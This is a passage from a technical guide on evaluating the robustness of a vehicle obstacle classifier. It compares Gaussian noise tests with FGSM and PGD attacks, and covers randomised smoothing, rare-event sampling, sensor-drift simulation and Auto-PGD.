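In the linear model with 100 channels, noise changes the score by 0.1·n₁ + 0.1·n₂ + … + 0.1·n₁₀₀, where nᵢ is the error in channel i. Each term has mean zero and variance 0.01σ². The errors are independent, so the hundred variances add up to σ² and the change in score has a standard deviation of σ.

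For any linear model, the standard deviation is σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights (1 in this case). FGSM changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights (10 in this case). The example obstacle has a margin of 1.0, so FGSM turns it into "clear" at ε = 0.1. Noise needs a much larger σ:

| σ | Margin, in standard deviations of the score | Share of draws that change the answer |
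|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | about 1 in 10²³ |
| 0.2 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 16% |

On the linear model, an FGSM step with ε = 0.05 lowers the score by 0.5, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves it by 0.1, and half the time in the harmless direction. The invented report lists ε and σ side by side, which makes the noise look harsher because σ is the larger number.

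The ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₂ ranges from 1 to √d, where d is the number of input features. It is √d when all the weights are equal in size, as they are here, and 1 when the model uses only one feature. For a detector that uses only the three numbers from the radar, the ratio is at most about 1.7, so a noise test is not much weaker than FGSM. For a camera image with 150,000 values, the ratio can be almost 400.

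The cancellation also depends on the errors being independent across channels. If all hundred sensors share a power supply whose fluctuations add the same error to every reading, the score changes by ten times that error. At σ = 0.1, this shared noise would change the answer in 16% of draws, compared with 1 in 10²³ for independent noise. The recording used to measure σ also gives the correlations between channels, and the test should reproduce them. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) analyses correlated noise for more general classifiers.

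Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d gap extends beyond linear models. They measured a perturbation's length as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a given input, they compared the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the answer with the length needed to change it in a randomly chosen direction. With high probability, the second length is about √d times the first, up to a constant factor, provided that the boundary between each pair of nearby classes is nearly flat.

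They also covered attackers with partial control, who can pick the worst perturbation only within a random subspace of m dimensions. Such an attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions therefore needs ten times the length, which in a large image may still be too small to see. The linear model behaves the same way. An attacker who controls 25 of its 100 channels has to lower each by 0.4, a perturbation of length 2, while one who controls all 100 has to lower each by only 0.1, a perturbation of length 1.

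Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, using subspaces that ranged from the whole input space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. The average measured length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. The networks were small or old by current standards, and the flatness condition is hard to check directly in a large network, so √d is best treated as a rule of thumb. It still explains why noise can rarely change a network's output even when the inputs lie very close to the decision boundary.

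### What errors under noise reveal about attacks

The same geometry also works in reverse. If random noise rarely finds errors even when the boundary is close, then a classifier that does make errors under noise must have a boundary that is very close indeed. Ford and colleagues turned this into a formula. For a linear model with error rate μ under noise of size σ, the distance to the nearest error is

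distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. On the linear model, σ = 0.5 gives an error rate of 2.3%, and Φ⁻¹(0.023) is −2, so the formula correctly gives a distance of 1.0 to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 on images with 3,072 values. A typical noise vector in that example has a length of 5.54, more than twenty times the distance to the nearest error, which is 0.23.

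For real networks, they compared the σ at which an image reached a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts, but individual images can be far from it. For example, one ImageNet network misclassified a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noise draws at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the panda as an indri (a lemur). That is about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle error.

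They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that requires no assumption about the classifier. If the error rate under noise is μ, at least half of the *noisy* inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The guarantee doesn't extend to the clean input, and finding no errors under noise doesn't imply that there are none nearby.

The noise test can therefore also check for gradient masking. It never computes a gradient, so a misleading gradient can't affect the result. Ford and colleagues ran it on several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that others had already shown to work only by disrupting gradients. None of the defences improved accuracy under noise. If a new version of the obstacle classifier does far better under FGSM but its noise curve hasn't changed, the team should suspect masking.

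Random draws can also find failures that masking hides. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input and checking that they succeed less often than the gradient-based attack. In the small masked network from the FGSM section, 12% of perturbations drawn uniformly from the budget of 0.05 would cause the failure that FGSM missed. That network has only one perturbed reading, and random search is much weaker when there are hundreds.

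The check stops working once a team trains on noise, as Zhang and colleagues' results for one small network design on CIFAR-10 show. The two noise columns give the share of each network's correct predictions that stayed correct under Gaussian noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Kept, noise scale 0.03 | Kept, noise scale 0.1 | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 96.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
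| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 98.7% | 67.4% | 0.05% |
| With PGD examples | 83.8% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 49.5% |

The three networks perform almost equally under slight noise, although one withstands about half the attacks and the other two withstand almost none. Their results differ more under heavier noise, which is a good reason to extend the curve well beyond the sensor's real noise. Training with noise improved accuracy under noise but not under attack. Ford and colleagues found that it helped moderately against attacks, but they trained their networks on much heavier noise, which may explain the difference.

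A network can also resist small adversarial perturbations but do worse than an ordinary network under Gaussian noise, so a good result in one test doesn't make the other unnecessary. Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained MNIST network that resists small perturbations by, in effect, rounding each pixel to black or white. Under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

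### How much a clean record proves

A classifier that makes no errors in 10,000 independent noisy trials could still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 for this classifier.

A classifier that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 11 errors an hour. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one error per thousand hours would take about 108 million trials without a single error. (For the invented team, all this is academic. Its 500 errors in 10,000 trials come to 1,800 an hour.)

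The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the vehicle will meet. A hundred draws on each of a hundred inputs give 10,000 trials but cover only a hundred scenes, and if one kind of scene in fifty causes errors, the test may never include it. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from a few drives amount to far fewer independent trials. Errors on the road will come in runs for the same reason. A vehicle that compares several frames may tolerate eleven errors spread over an hour, but eleven in a row leave it without a correct classification for more than a second.

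A million random trials would almost certainly miss the extreme case, Carlini and colleagues' one-in-a-billion failure. A tester would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and more to measure its rate. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a paper on the reliability of engineered systems, gives the usual rule that plain sampling needs about 10ʳ⁺² draws to estimate a probability near 10⁻ʳ to within 10%. For a one-in-a-billion failure, that is 10¹¹ draws.

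### Sampling rare failures

Rare-event sampling reduces this number by steering the draws towards failure and correcting for the steering afterwards. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called multi-level splitting to neural networks. It uses the classifier's margin as well as its answer:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy inputs and keep the tenth with the smallest margins.
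2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that would take its margin back above the cut-off. The moves follow the noise distribution, so the new set is a fair sample of noisy inputs below the cut-off.
3. Keep the tenth of the new set with the smallest margins, and repeat until the margin reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the probability by a tenth, so a one-in-a-billion failure takes about nine rounds. At Webb and colleagues' settings, each round needs about 10 million runs of the network, for a total of about 90 million instead of 100 billion.

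They tried the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 requirements that other researchers had already checked by formal proof. The network could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations for all 172, while plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed 8. Splitting typically took 3 seconds per requirement, against about 3 minutes for plain sampling. They also ran the method on an image network with two million parameters, and its results matched those of plain sampling wherever plain sampling could produce one.

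This is only a partial remedy. The method needs a stopping point, so it treats any probability below a chosen threshold as zero. It can also miss a separate region of failures if all the samples have moved towards another one. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested a related family of methods on an example with three failure regions, and some of the methods missed the third and gave biased estimates. Webb and colleagues point out that against a real adversary, the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

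A failure rate of one in a billion under Gaussian noise also depends on the far tails of the normal distribution. Nobody has measured a sensor's noise that far out, and no sampling method can fix this. In the Gaussian model, a reading is more than six standard deviations off about twice in a billion readings, but a real sensor with a loose connector might be that far off once a minute. Below a certain rate, the estimate therefore reflects the assumption of normal noise rather than the vehicle's actual failure rate.

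### Randomised smoothing

Gaussian sampling does support a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size in one case, a method called randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method uses an existing classifier, the base classifier, to build a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer.

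Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This is Ford and colleagues' formula with p = 1 − μ. In the proof, an attacker shifts the input by a perturbation of length L, which shifts every noisy copy by the same perturbation. The base classifier may then misclassify some copies that it used to classify correctly. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all base classifiers with the same p, a linear one loses the most votes for the right class. For a linear classifier, the right class's share of the vote falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ), which stays above one half as long as L is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The guarantee therefore holds for any base classifier, with no assumptions about the network.

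On the linear model with σ = 0.5, p is 97.7% and R is 1.0. In practice the tester has to estimate p. Cohen and colleagues used 100 draws to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh draws to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If the classifier labelled 97,725 of those draws "obstacle", the lower bound would be about 97.6% and the certified radius about 0.99. Even if all 100,000 draws agree, the method can't certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ.

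The guarantee doesn't extend to the base classifier. Suppose the linear model had a defect that made it report "clear" whenever all hundred readings were between 0.04 and 0.06 below their values in the example input. An FGSM step with ε = 0.05 lowers every reading by 0.05, so the base classifier would miss the obstacle, even though the perturbation's length of 0.5 is well inside the certified radius. The chance that a noisy copy at σ = 0.5 falls into the defect is about 1 in 10¹⁸⁰, so the defect has practically no effect on p or on the certificate. The certificate is still correct because the smoothed classifier uses noisy copies of the shifted input, and the base classifier labels about 84% of them "obstacle".

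A team that wants the guarantee therefore has to run the smoothed classifier in the vehicle, and that classifier is slow. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction, too slow for ten decisions a second on their hardware. It also abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Certifying the radius for one image took 110 seconds. Newer methods are faster. For example, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold.

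The method also lowers accuracy. The base classifier has to train on noisy images to classify them reliably, and a larger σ allows larger radii but makes classes harder to tell apart. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier at a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Their best at a radius of 2.0 had 19% and 57%.

These radii are small by FGSM's measure. If an attacker changes all 150,000 values of an image by the same amount, a total length of 0.5 allows only about a third of one 8-bit step per value. A certificate at that radius is much stronger evidence than passing an FGSM test, but it covers a much smaller perturbation budget.

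*LipNeXt* (2026) develops networks whose guarantees involve no sampling. It argues that smoothing is unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, because smoothing can certify an input wrongly, typically with a probability below 0.1%. For a vehicle, the amount of computation smoothing needs seems the bigger obstacle, since few other parts of a safety argument are certain to within 0.1%.

The formula takes the value of p for a single input, but the invented team's 95% is an average over 10,000 inputs with one draw each, so the team can't use it to get a certificate. That average could mean that every input survives 95% of draws, or that 9,500 inputs survive all of them and 500 survive none.

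## Simulating sensor drift

The fictional team drew fresh noise for every input and called it sensor drift. For a classifier that looks at one frame at a time, this covers one narrow kind of sensor bias. But drift errors usually persist from frame to frame and move together across channels, and this method covers neither behavior.

### Errors that persist and errors that channels share

Suppose each of the linear model's 100 channels has its own constant bias, drawn once per vehicle from a normal distribution with σ = 0.5. A single frame from such a vehicle has the same distribution as a frame with fresh noise of σ = 0.5, so no test on single frames can distinguish the two. In both cases the model receives the true readings plus 100 independent draws, and it misses the example obstacle 2.3% of the time.

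Over a whole drive, noise drawn afresh for each frame makes every vehicle miss the obstacle in about 2.3% of its frames. If each vehicle has a constant bias instead, 2.3% of the vehicles miss the obstacle in every frame and the others never do.

If the vehicle averages 25 successive readings of an unchanging scene, the noise falls by a factor of √25, from σ = 0.5 to 0.1, and the chance of missing the obstacle falls from 2.3% to about 1 in 10²³. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias, so a system that averages over time can easily pass a test that adds fresh noise to each reading and still fail when a sensor drifts.

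Drift also tends to affect many channels at once, for instance when several sensors warm up in the same housing. If an ordinary temperature change lowered all hundred readings by 0.12, it would have the same effect as an attacker's FGSM step with ε = 0.12. The score would fall from 1.0 to −0.2, and the model would output "clear" for as long as the drift lasted. Averaging 25 readings would not reduce the shift.

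That depends on the weights. If half of them were −0.1 and the obstacle still scored 1.0, the same drift would take 0.6 off the score through the positive weights and add 0.6 through the negative ones, leaving it at 1.0. This model would instead be vulnerable to drift that lowers the readings with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. A drift test with the right error size but the wrong correlation between channels can therefore be far too easy or far too hard.

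### Four models of a slow error

Write each reading as the true value plus a slow error b and fresh noise n:

yₜ = xₜ + bₜ + nₜ

Four common models differ only in how b changes. Below, Δt is the time between readings and each zₜ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution.

| Model | Formula |
|---|---|
| Constant bias | bₜ = b₀ |
| Linear drift | bₜ = b₀ + r·t |
| Random walk | bₜ₊Δt = bₜ + q·√Δt·zₜ |
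| First-order Gauss–Markov | bₜ₊Δt = φ·bₜ + s·√(1 − φ²)·zₜ, with φ = e^(−Δt/τ) |

A linear drift of −0.01 per minute, shared by all channels, uses up the linear model's margin in ten minutes. The typical size of a random walk with a typical step of 0.01 per minute grows with the square root of time, so it takes about 100 minutes to reach 0.1. Half the time, the walk goes in the harmless direction. It is also unbounded, so a long simulation eventually produces errors that no working sensor would have.

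The Gauss–Markov model fixes this by pulling the error back towards zero. The error keeps a standard deviation of s, and the correlation time τ sets how long it persists: after τ seconds, the correlation with its earlier value has fallen to 37%. If τ is much shorter than the time between readings, the model produces fresh noise, and if τ is much longer than the drive, it produces a nearly constant bias. One formula therefore covers the whole range between the team's test and a fixed bias. (Statistical software often calls it a first-order autoregressive process, which *A Computationally Efficient Framework for Automatic Inertial Sensor Calibration* (2016) describes as the same model with different parameters.)

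The next table applies these models to the example obstacle at ten frames a second.

| Error | Missed, single frames | Missed, average of 25 | When the misses occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise, σ = 0.5, independent channels | 2.3% | about 1 in 10²³ | isolated frames |
| Constant bias, σ = 0.5, independent channels | 2.3% | 2.3% | every frame, in 2.3% of vehicles |
| Gauss–Markov, s = 0.05, τ = 100 s, shared by all channels | 2.3% | 2.2% | runs of about 24 frames on average |
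| Shared drift that has reached −0.12 | 100% | 100% | every frame |

A test on unrelated stored frames would give the same accuracy for the first three rows. The error in the third row is a tenth the size of the noise in the first, but it reduces single-frame accuracy as much because all channels share it.

Simulators often combine the models. *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) describes each inertial sensor's error with three numbers, one each for a starting offset, a random walk and white noise (noise drawn independently for each reading). *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) and *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* both treat noise and drift as separate faults.

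### Measuring drift with Allan variance

The standard deviation of a recording lumps noise and slow error together. Allan variance separates them by measuring how much the sensor's average changes from one stretch of time to the next. *MoE-Gyro* (2025), a paper on cleaning up gyroscope signals, sets out the usual calculation:

1. Record the sensor while nothing it measures is changing.
2. Cut the recording into consecutive clusters of T seconds and average the readings in each.
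3. Subtract each average from the next, square the differences, take their mean and halve it. The result is the Allan variance for that T.
4. Repeat for other values of T and plot the square root, called the Allan deviation, against T with both axes logarithmic.

Longer clusters average out more of the noise, so the curve starts by falling. A slow error has more time to change between long clusters than between short ones, so at some point the curve levels off or rises. Each kind of error leaves its own shape:

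| Error | Allan deviation | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| White noise, m readings per cluster | σ/√m | −1/2 |
| Gauss–Markov | peak of about 0.62·s near T = 1.9·τ | rises, then falls |
| Random walk | q·√(T/3) | +1/2 |
| Linear drift | r·T/√2 (for positive r) | +1 |
| Constant bias | 0 | none |

Real curves usually have a flat stretch at the bottom, which engineers call bias instability. None of the four models reproduces it exactly, and *Learning IMU Bias with Diffusion Model* (2025) notes that it is defined only in terms of frequencies. A Gauss–Markov process is a common substitute. *The Setting of IMU Parameters in Kalman Filtering-based Information Fusion* (2026) shows how to read the process's parameters off the plot, but says they still need tuning.

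One accelerometer in *Towards Navigation-Grade and Deployable Optomechanical Accelerometry* (2025) shows the typical pattern. Its curve fell with a slope of −1/2, reached its minimum at 579 seconds, and then rose with contributions of slope 1/2 and 1. A recording of a few minutes is long enough to measure σ but would have shown only the noise. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on very little data, since even a 16-hour recording contains only 16 one-hour clusters.

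Shalaby, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *MILUV*, made such a recording by leaving three quadcopters on foam for 16 hours. They fitted a Gauss–Markov process plus a random walk to each axis of the accelerometers and gyroscopes. The correlation times ranged from 1 second to more than 12 minutes. For the same axis of the flight controller's accelerometer, the correlation time was 94.6 seconds on one drone and 1.6 and 1.0 seconds on the other two. A tester who used one drone's value for the whole fleet would badly misjudge how long the error persists.

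The same comparison can expose a faulty simulator. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) compared more than nine hours of data from a real inertial sensor with the output of an underwater-robot simulator. The original simulator produced almost only white noise and lacked the real sensor's slow bias drift, so anyone who tested a robot in it was unknowingly running the invented team's test.

Allan variance cannot measure a constant bias, because the bias cancels when one average is subtracted from the next. Measuring it requires a reference of known value. Allan variance also describes a sensor's errors only while the sensor is stationary in a stable climate. The tutorial *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) lists errors that appear only when the sensor moves or the temperature changes, and warns against choosing a sensor on its Allan variance alone.

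### Three years of gas-sensor drift

The best-documented drift in machine learning comes from chemical sensing. The Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset contains 13,910 measurements of six gases, taken by 16 metal-oxide sensors over three years and divided into ten batches by date. The data show how real drift can affect a classifier, but the size and speed of this drift don't directly apply to vehicles, because gas sensors age and pick up contamination in ways that cameras and radars don't.

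Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, tested classifiers on each of ten batches in turn after training them on the other nine. Accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.89. They compare this with an accuracy near 1 from a different experiment, in which other hardware identified infections on acorns by smell, so the drop they describe mixes the effect of drift with a change of task and equipment. In most of their tests, the classifier also trained on batches recorded after the test batch, which no deployed system can do.

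In *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, Landers (2026) kept the batches in order, training a network on batches 1 and 2, choosing settings with batches 3 to 5, and treating batches 6 to 10 as deployment. With ordinary training, accuracy on the deployment batches, averaged over five gases, was only 57.6%. Sensor drift may not explain all of the errors, because gas concentrations also varied between batches.

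Landers then estimated the direction of the drift from the first five batches. Each measurement has 128 features, whose values depend on the gas, its concentration and the state of the sensors. Landers fitted and removed the effect of gas and concentration, averaged what remained in each batch, and took the differences between consecutive batches. The four differences span a four-dimensional subspace of the 128-dimensional feature space. Landers trained a second network with a penalty for sensitivity to changes within that subspace.

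| Training penalty | Accuracy on batches 6–10 | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 2.15 |
| Four estimated drift directions | 68.0% | 1.24 |
| Four random directions (mean of ten choices) | 57.4% | 2.12 |
| All 128 directions equally | 50.3% | 1.27 |

The estimated subspace did better than all ten random ones. So the later drift must have lain partly in directions that were already visible in the early batches, and random directions mostly missed it. A single estimated direction didn't help either, with a loss of 2.16. The method in the last row has roughly the same effect as training on small Gaussian noise, which also discourages a network from reacting to changes in any direction. It reduced the loss but also lowered accuracy by seven points.

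This is evidence about training, but a tester can use the same estimate to build perturbations, by adding errors along the recorded directions instead of equally in all directions. Past drift does not always predict later drift, though. On a second dataset, from an air-quality monitor in an Italian city, directions estimated before deployment were almost as far from the later drift as random ones (59° versus 66°). The penalty based on these directions reduced the average error in seven of ten runs, compared with nine of ten for directions estimated afterwards from the deployment data.

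### Recorded drift in vehicle sensors

Recordings from vehicle sensors are shorter and more scattered, and few of them include a classifier. They still give a sense of scale.

For inertial sensors, the 2017 tutorial compares gyroscope readings from a stationary phone in the first and last minutes of a 55-minute recording. The bias on one axis had changed by about 0.0003 radians per second, enough to add one degree of heading error per minute if uncorrected. The biases on the three axes changed by different amounts and not all in the same direction, so equal drift on every channel would be a poor model of this sensor.

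Lidar drift can be tiny. In *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017), the measured distance to a wall fell by more than 5 mm during the first 15 minutes of warm-up. For an obstacle detector whose range readings have a standard deviation of 20 m, 5 mm is 0.00025 on the standardised scale. In *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling*, Laconte, Deschênes and colleagues (2018) found a much larger error in three lidars, a bias of up to 20 cm on surfaces the beam strikes at a shallow angle. This bias isn't drift, because it depends on the scene rather than on time, but it too persists for as long as the geometry stays the same, whereas engineers usually model lidar error as Gaussian noise with mean zero.

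The camera in *Auto-calibration Method Using Stop Signs for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications* (2020) changed more. Over four calibrations in 12 km of ordinary driving, its measured focal length rose each time, from 1,810 to 1,935 pixels. Some of that increase may be calibration error. If the whole increase was real, software that still used the first value to judge distance by apparent size would place a car at 40 m about 2.6 m too close.

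There is less evidence on radar. *Robust Radar Mounting Angle Estimation in Operational Driving Conditions* (2025) explains that vibration and collisions can change a radar's mounting angle, and that an error of 0.05° can cause substantial errors in locating the vehicle. The same error shifts the measured position of an obstacle 40 m away sideways by only 3.5 cm. The importance of drift therefore depends on how the system uses the reading, and a test of the obstacle classifier alone would miss the effect on navigation.

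### Building the drift test

The test needs whole drives with the frames in order, preferably recorded soon after a calibration so they contain little drift already. The invented team's 10,000 inputs can't be used for this test if they are unrelated frames.

The tester then estimates the drift from logs. A long stationary recording gives the Allan curve, but most logs come from moving vehicles, where real changes in the scene hide changes in the sensor. Shalaby and colleagues used motion capture in flight to calculate what an ideal inertial sensor would have read, subtracted that from the actual readings, and smoothed the difference. A team without such a reference could park its vehicles in front of the same wall every morning. The subtraction matters because when Landers estimated drift directions in the air-quality data from all the inputs, including weather, the resulting penalty made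 predictions worse.

These estimates should keep the correlation between channels. The simplest way is to replay recorded stretches of drift on all channels together. To generate new ones, the tester can compute the covariance matrix of the drift's step-to-step changes and find a matrix L for which L times its transpose equals that covariance. Multiplying independent normal draws by L gives them the recorded correlations. In pseudocode, with phi as one value of φ per channel:

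```
for onset, duration, seed in test_plan:
    rng = generator(seed)
    b0  = startup_bias(rng)                  # new at every power-up
    d, correction = 0, 0
    for t, x in enumerate(drive):            # frames in order
        if onset <= t < onset + duration:
            d = phi * d + L @ rng.normal(n_channels)
        y = clip(x + b0 + d, low, high)      # x already contains real noise
        if t in recalibration_times:
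            correction = recalibrate(y)      # the vehicle's own routine
        record system(y - correction)
```

Each run starts with a new bias because, as *Learning IMU Bias with Diffusion Model* notes, an inertial sensor's bias also changes when someone switches it off and on. The tests need several onsets and durations because a system may handle a drift present from the start but not one that begins halfway through a bend. A drift lasting only a few frames may disappear in the system's averaging, while a very slow one may never change fast enough to trigger an alarm. In this code, d keeps its last value when the drift stops, so the error remains until recalibration removes it.

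The simulation also requires many random seeds. An hour of driving at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames, but if the drift has a correlation time of 100 seconds, they provide only about as much information about its average effect as 18 independent draws.

Some published drift tests leave out the change over time. *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (2026) simulates "calibration drift" by giving the camera a random misalignment of up to 5° and 0.5 m at the start of a one-minute drive. This is a sensible test of whether software can recover from a bad calibration, but it doesn't show whether the software would detect one that worsens gradually.

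The test should include recalibration because it limits drift and can itself go wrong. The phone in the 2017 tutorial recalibrates its gyroscope only while it is stationary. In a vehicle with the same policy, drift would be greatest at the end of a long motorway drive, so the test should include drives without a stop. *So you think you can track?* (2023), a study of roadside traffic cameras, shows that the frequency of recalibration also matters. A single correction, averaged over the whole day, removed the long-term error in the cameras' alignment but left most of the short-term fluctuation, which only repeated re-estimation could follow.

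A correction can also leave a larger error than the drift caused. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tested an automatic method for realigning a camera and a lidar, which turned a mild rotation error of 1.25° into one of 6.24°. At 40 m, the larger error can shift a lidar point by up to 4.4 m, compared with 0.9 m before the correction. The code above therefore runs the vehicle's real correction routine instead of resetting the error to zero. For gas sensors, Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, describe recalibration with labelled field data as reliable but often impractical, because someone has to supply the labels. A test that assumes perfect labels after every drive would have the same problem.

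The last step is to check the simulation against recorded episodes kept out of the estimate. The simulated and recorded errors should have similar Allan curves and similar correlations between channels. The system's accuracy on the recorded episodes should also fall within the range from the simulated ones. If accuracy is clearly lower, the drift model has missed something that matters to this system, even if the curves match. A team with no recorded episodes can still run the test, but it should label the result with the model and its parameters, such as "shared Gauss–Markov bias, s = 0.05, τ = 100 s", instead of "sensor drift".

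## Running stronger and adaptive attacks

The hypothetical team's 91% accuracy under FGSM is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Attacks that search the allowed perturbations more thoroughly usually lower that bound, sometimes to zero. But an attack can fail for technical reasons, and the resulting accuracy then looks like a robust classifier's. Much of the work in a serious evaluation is showing that the attack would have found failures if they existed.

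### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, and recomputes the gradient after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general-purpose attack. If z is the current perturbed input and α is the step size, each step is

z ← P(z + α · sign(∇J(z)))

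P is the projection, which brings z back into the budget if the step has carried it outside. When the budget limits each feature separately, projecting just means clipping. Suppose a reading is 0.40 and ε is 0.05, so the allowed values run from 0.35 to 0.45. A step of 0.02 from 0.44 would reach 0.46, and the projection returns it to 0.45. In pseudocode:

```
for r in range(restarts):
    z = clip(x + uniform(-eps, eps), low, high)    # random start
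    for t in range(steps):
        g = gradient(loss(model(preprocess(z)), label), z)
        z = z + alpha * sign(g)
        z = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)              # projection
        z = clip(z, low, high)                     # valid sensor range
        if model(preprocess(round_to_sensor_steps(z))) != label:
            record a failure and stop
```

As with FGSM, each feature can have its own ε, and the step size α should then be the same fraction of every feature's ε. The steps must also add up to at least 2ε, the distance from one end of a feature's allowed range to the other, so ten steps of ε/10 are too few.

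On the linear model, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM. On the small masked network from the FGSM section, it can do better if it starts from random points. That network fails when its one reading rises by more than about 0.038, but the gradient at the clean input points downwards, so PGD from the clean input moves to −0.05 and stays there, however many steps it takes. A random start has a 30% chance of landing beyond the kink at +0.02, where the gradient leads up to the failure, so ten random starts find the failure 97% of the time.

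Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples and then attacked them with increasing effort. Accuracy fell as follows, with ε = 0.3 for the MNIST digits and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
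| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

FGSM overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robustness by at least ten points, even though that network showed no sign of masked gradients. The gap was more than seventy points for Kurakin and colleagues' network, which was trained on single-step attacks.

Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around a few images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find points with much higher loss than PGD does. This has held up fairly well for networks trained with their method, but poorly for many others.

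### Step size and loss

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size α, which the tester has to guess. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed the guess with Auto-PGD, which requires the tester to choose only the number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget, and the attack checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. The attack therefore searches widely at first and locally later.

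The choice of loss can matter more. The margin loss avoids the saturation that can defeat cross-entropy, because it uses the scores directly:

margin loss = (highest score of a wrong class) − (score of the true class)

The highest incorrect-class score minus the correct-class score is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Croce and Hein divided this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and called the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. Multiplying all the scores by 200 changes neither the network's decisions nor this loss.

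Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss. Switching to Auto-PGD lowered each average by only about one percentage point. On some individual networks, however, an attack failed badly with one loss and succeeded with another. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.0% under Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that targets particular wrong classes.

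The DLR loss divides by a difference that includes the third-highest class score, so it needs at least three classes. The targeted version also uses the fourth-highest score, so it needs at least four. The hypothetical obstacle detector has only two classes, so its testers should use the margin loss.

### AutoAttack and the case for an attack without gradients

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package with fixed settings:

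1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, which tries in turn to force each of the nine most likely wrong classes, with 100 steps for each.
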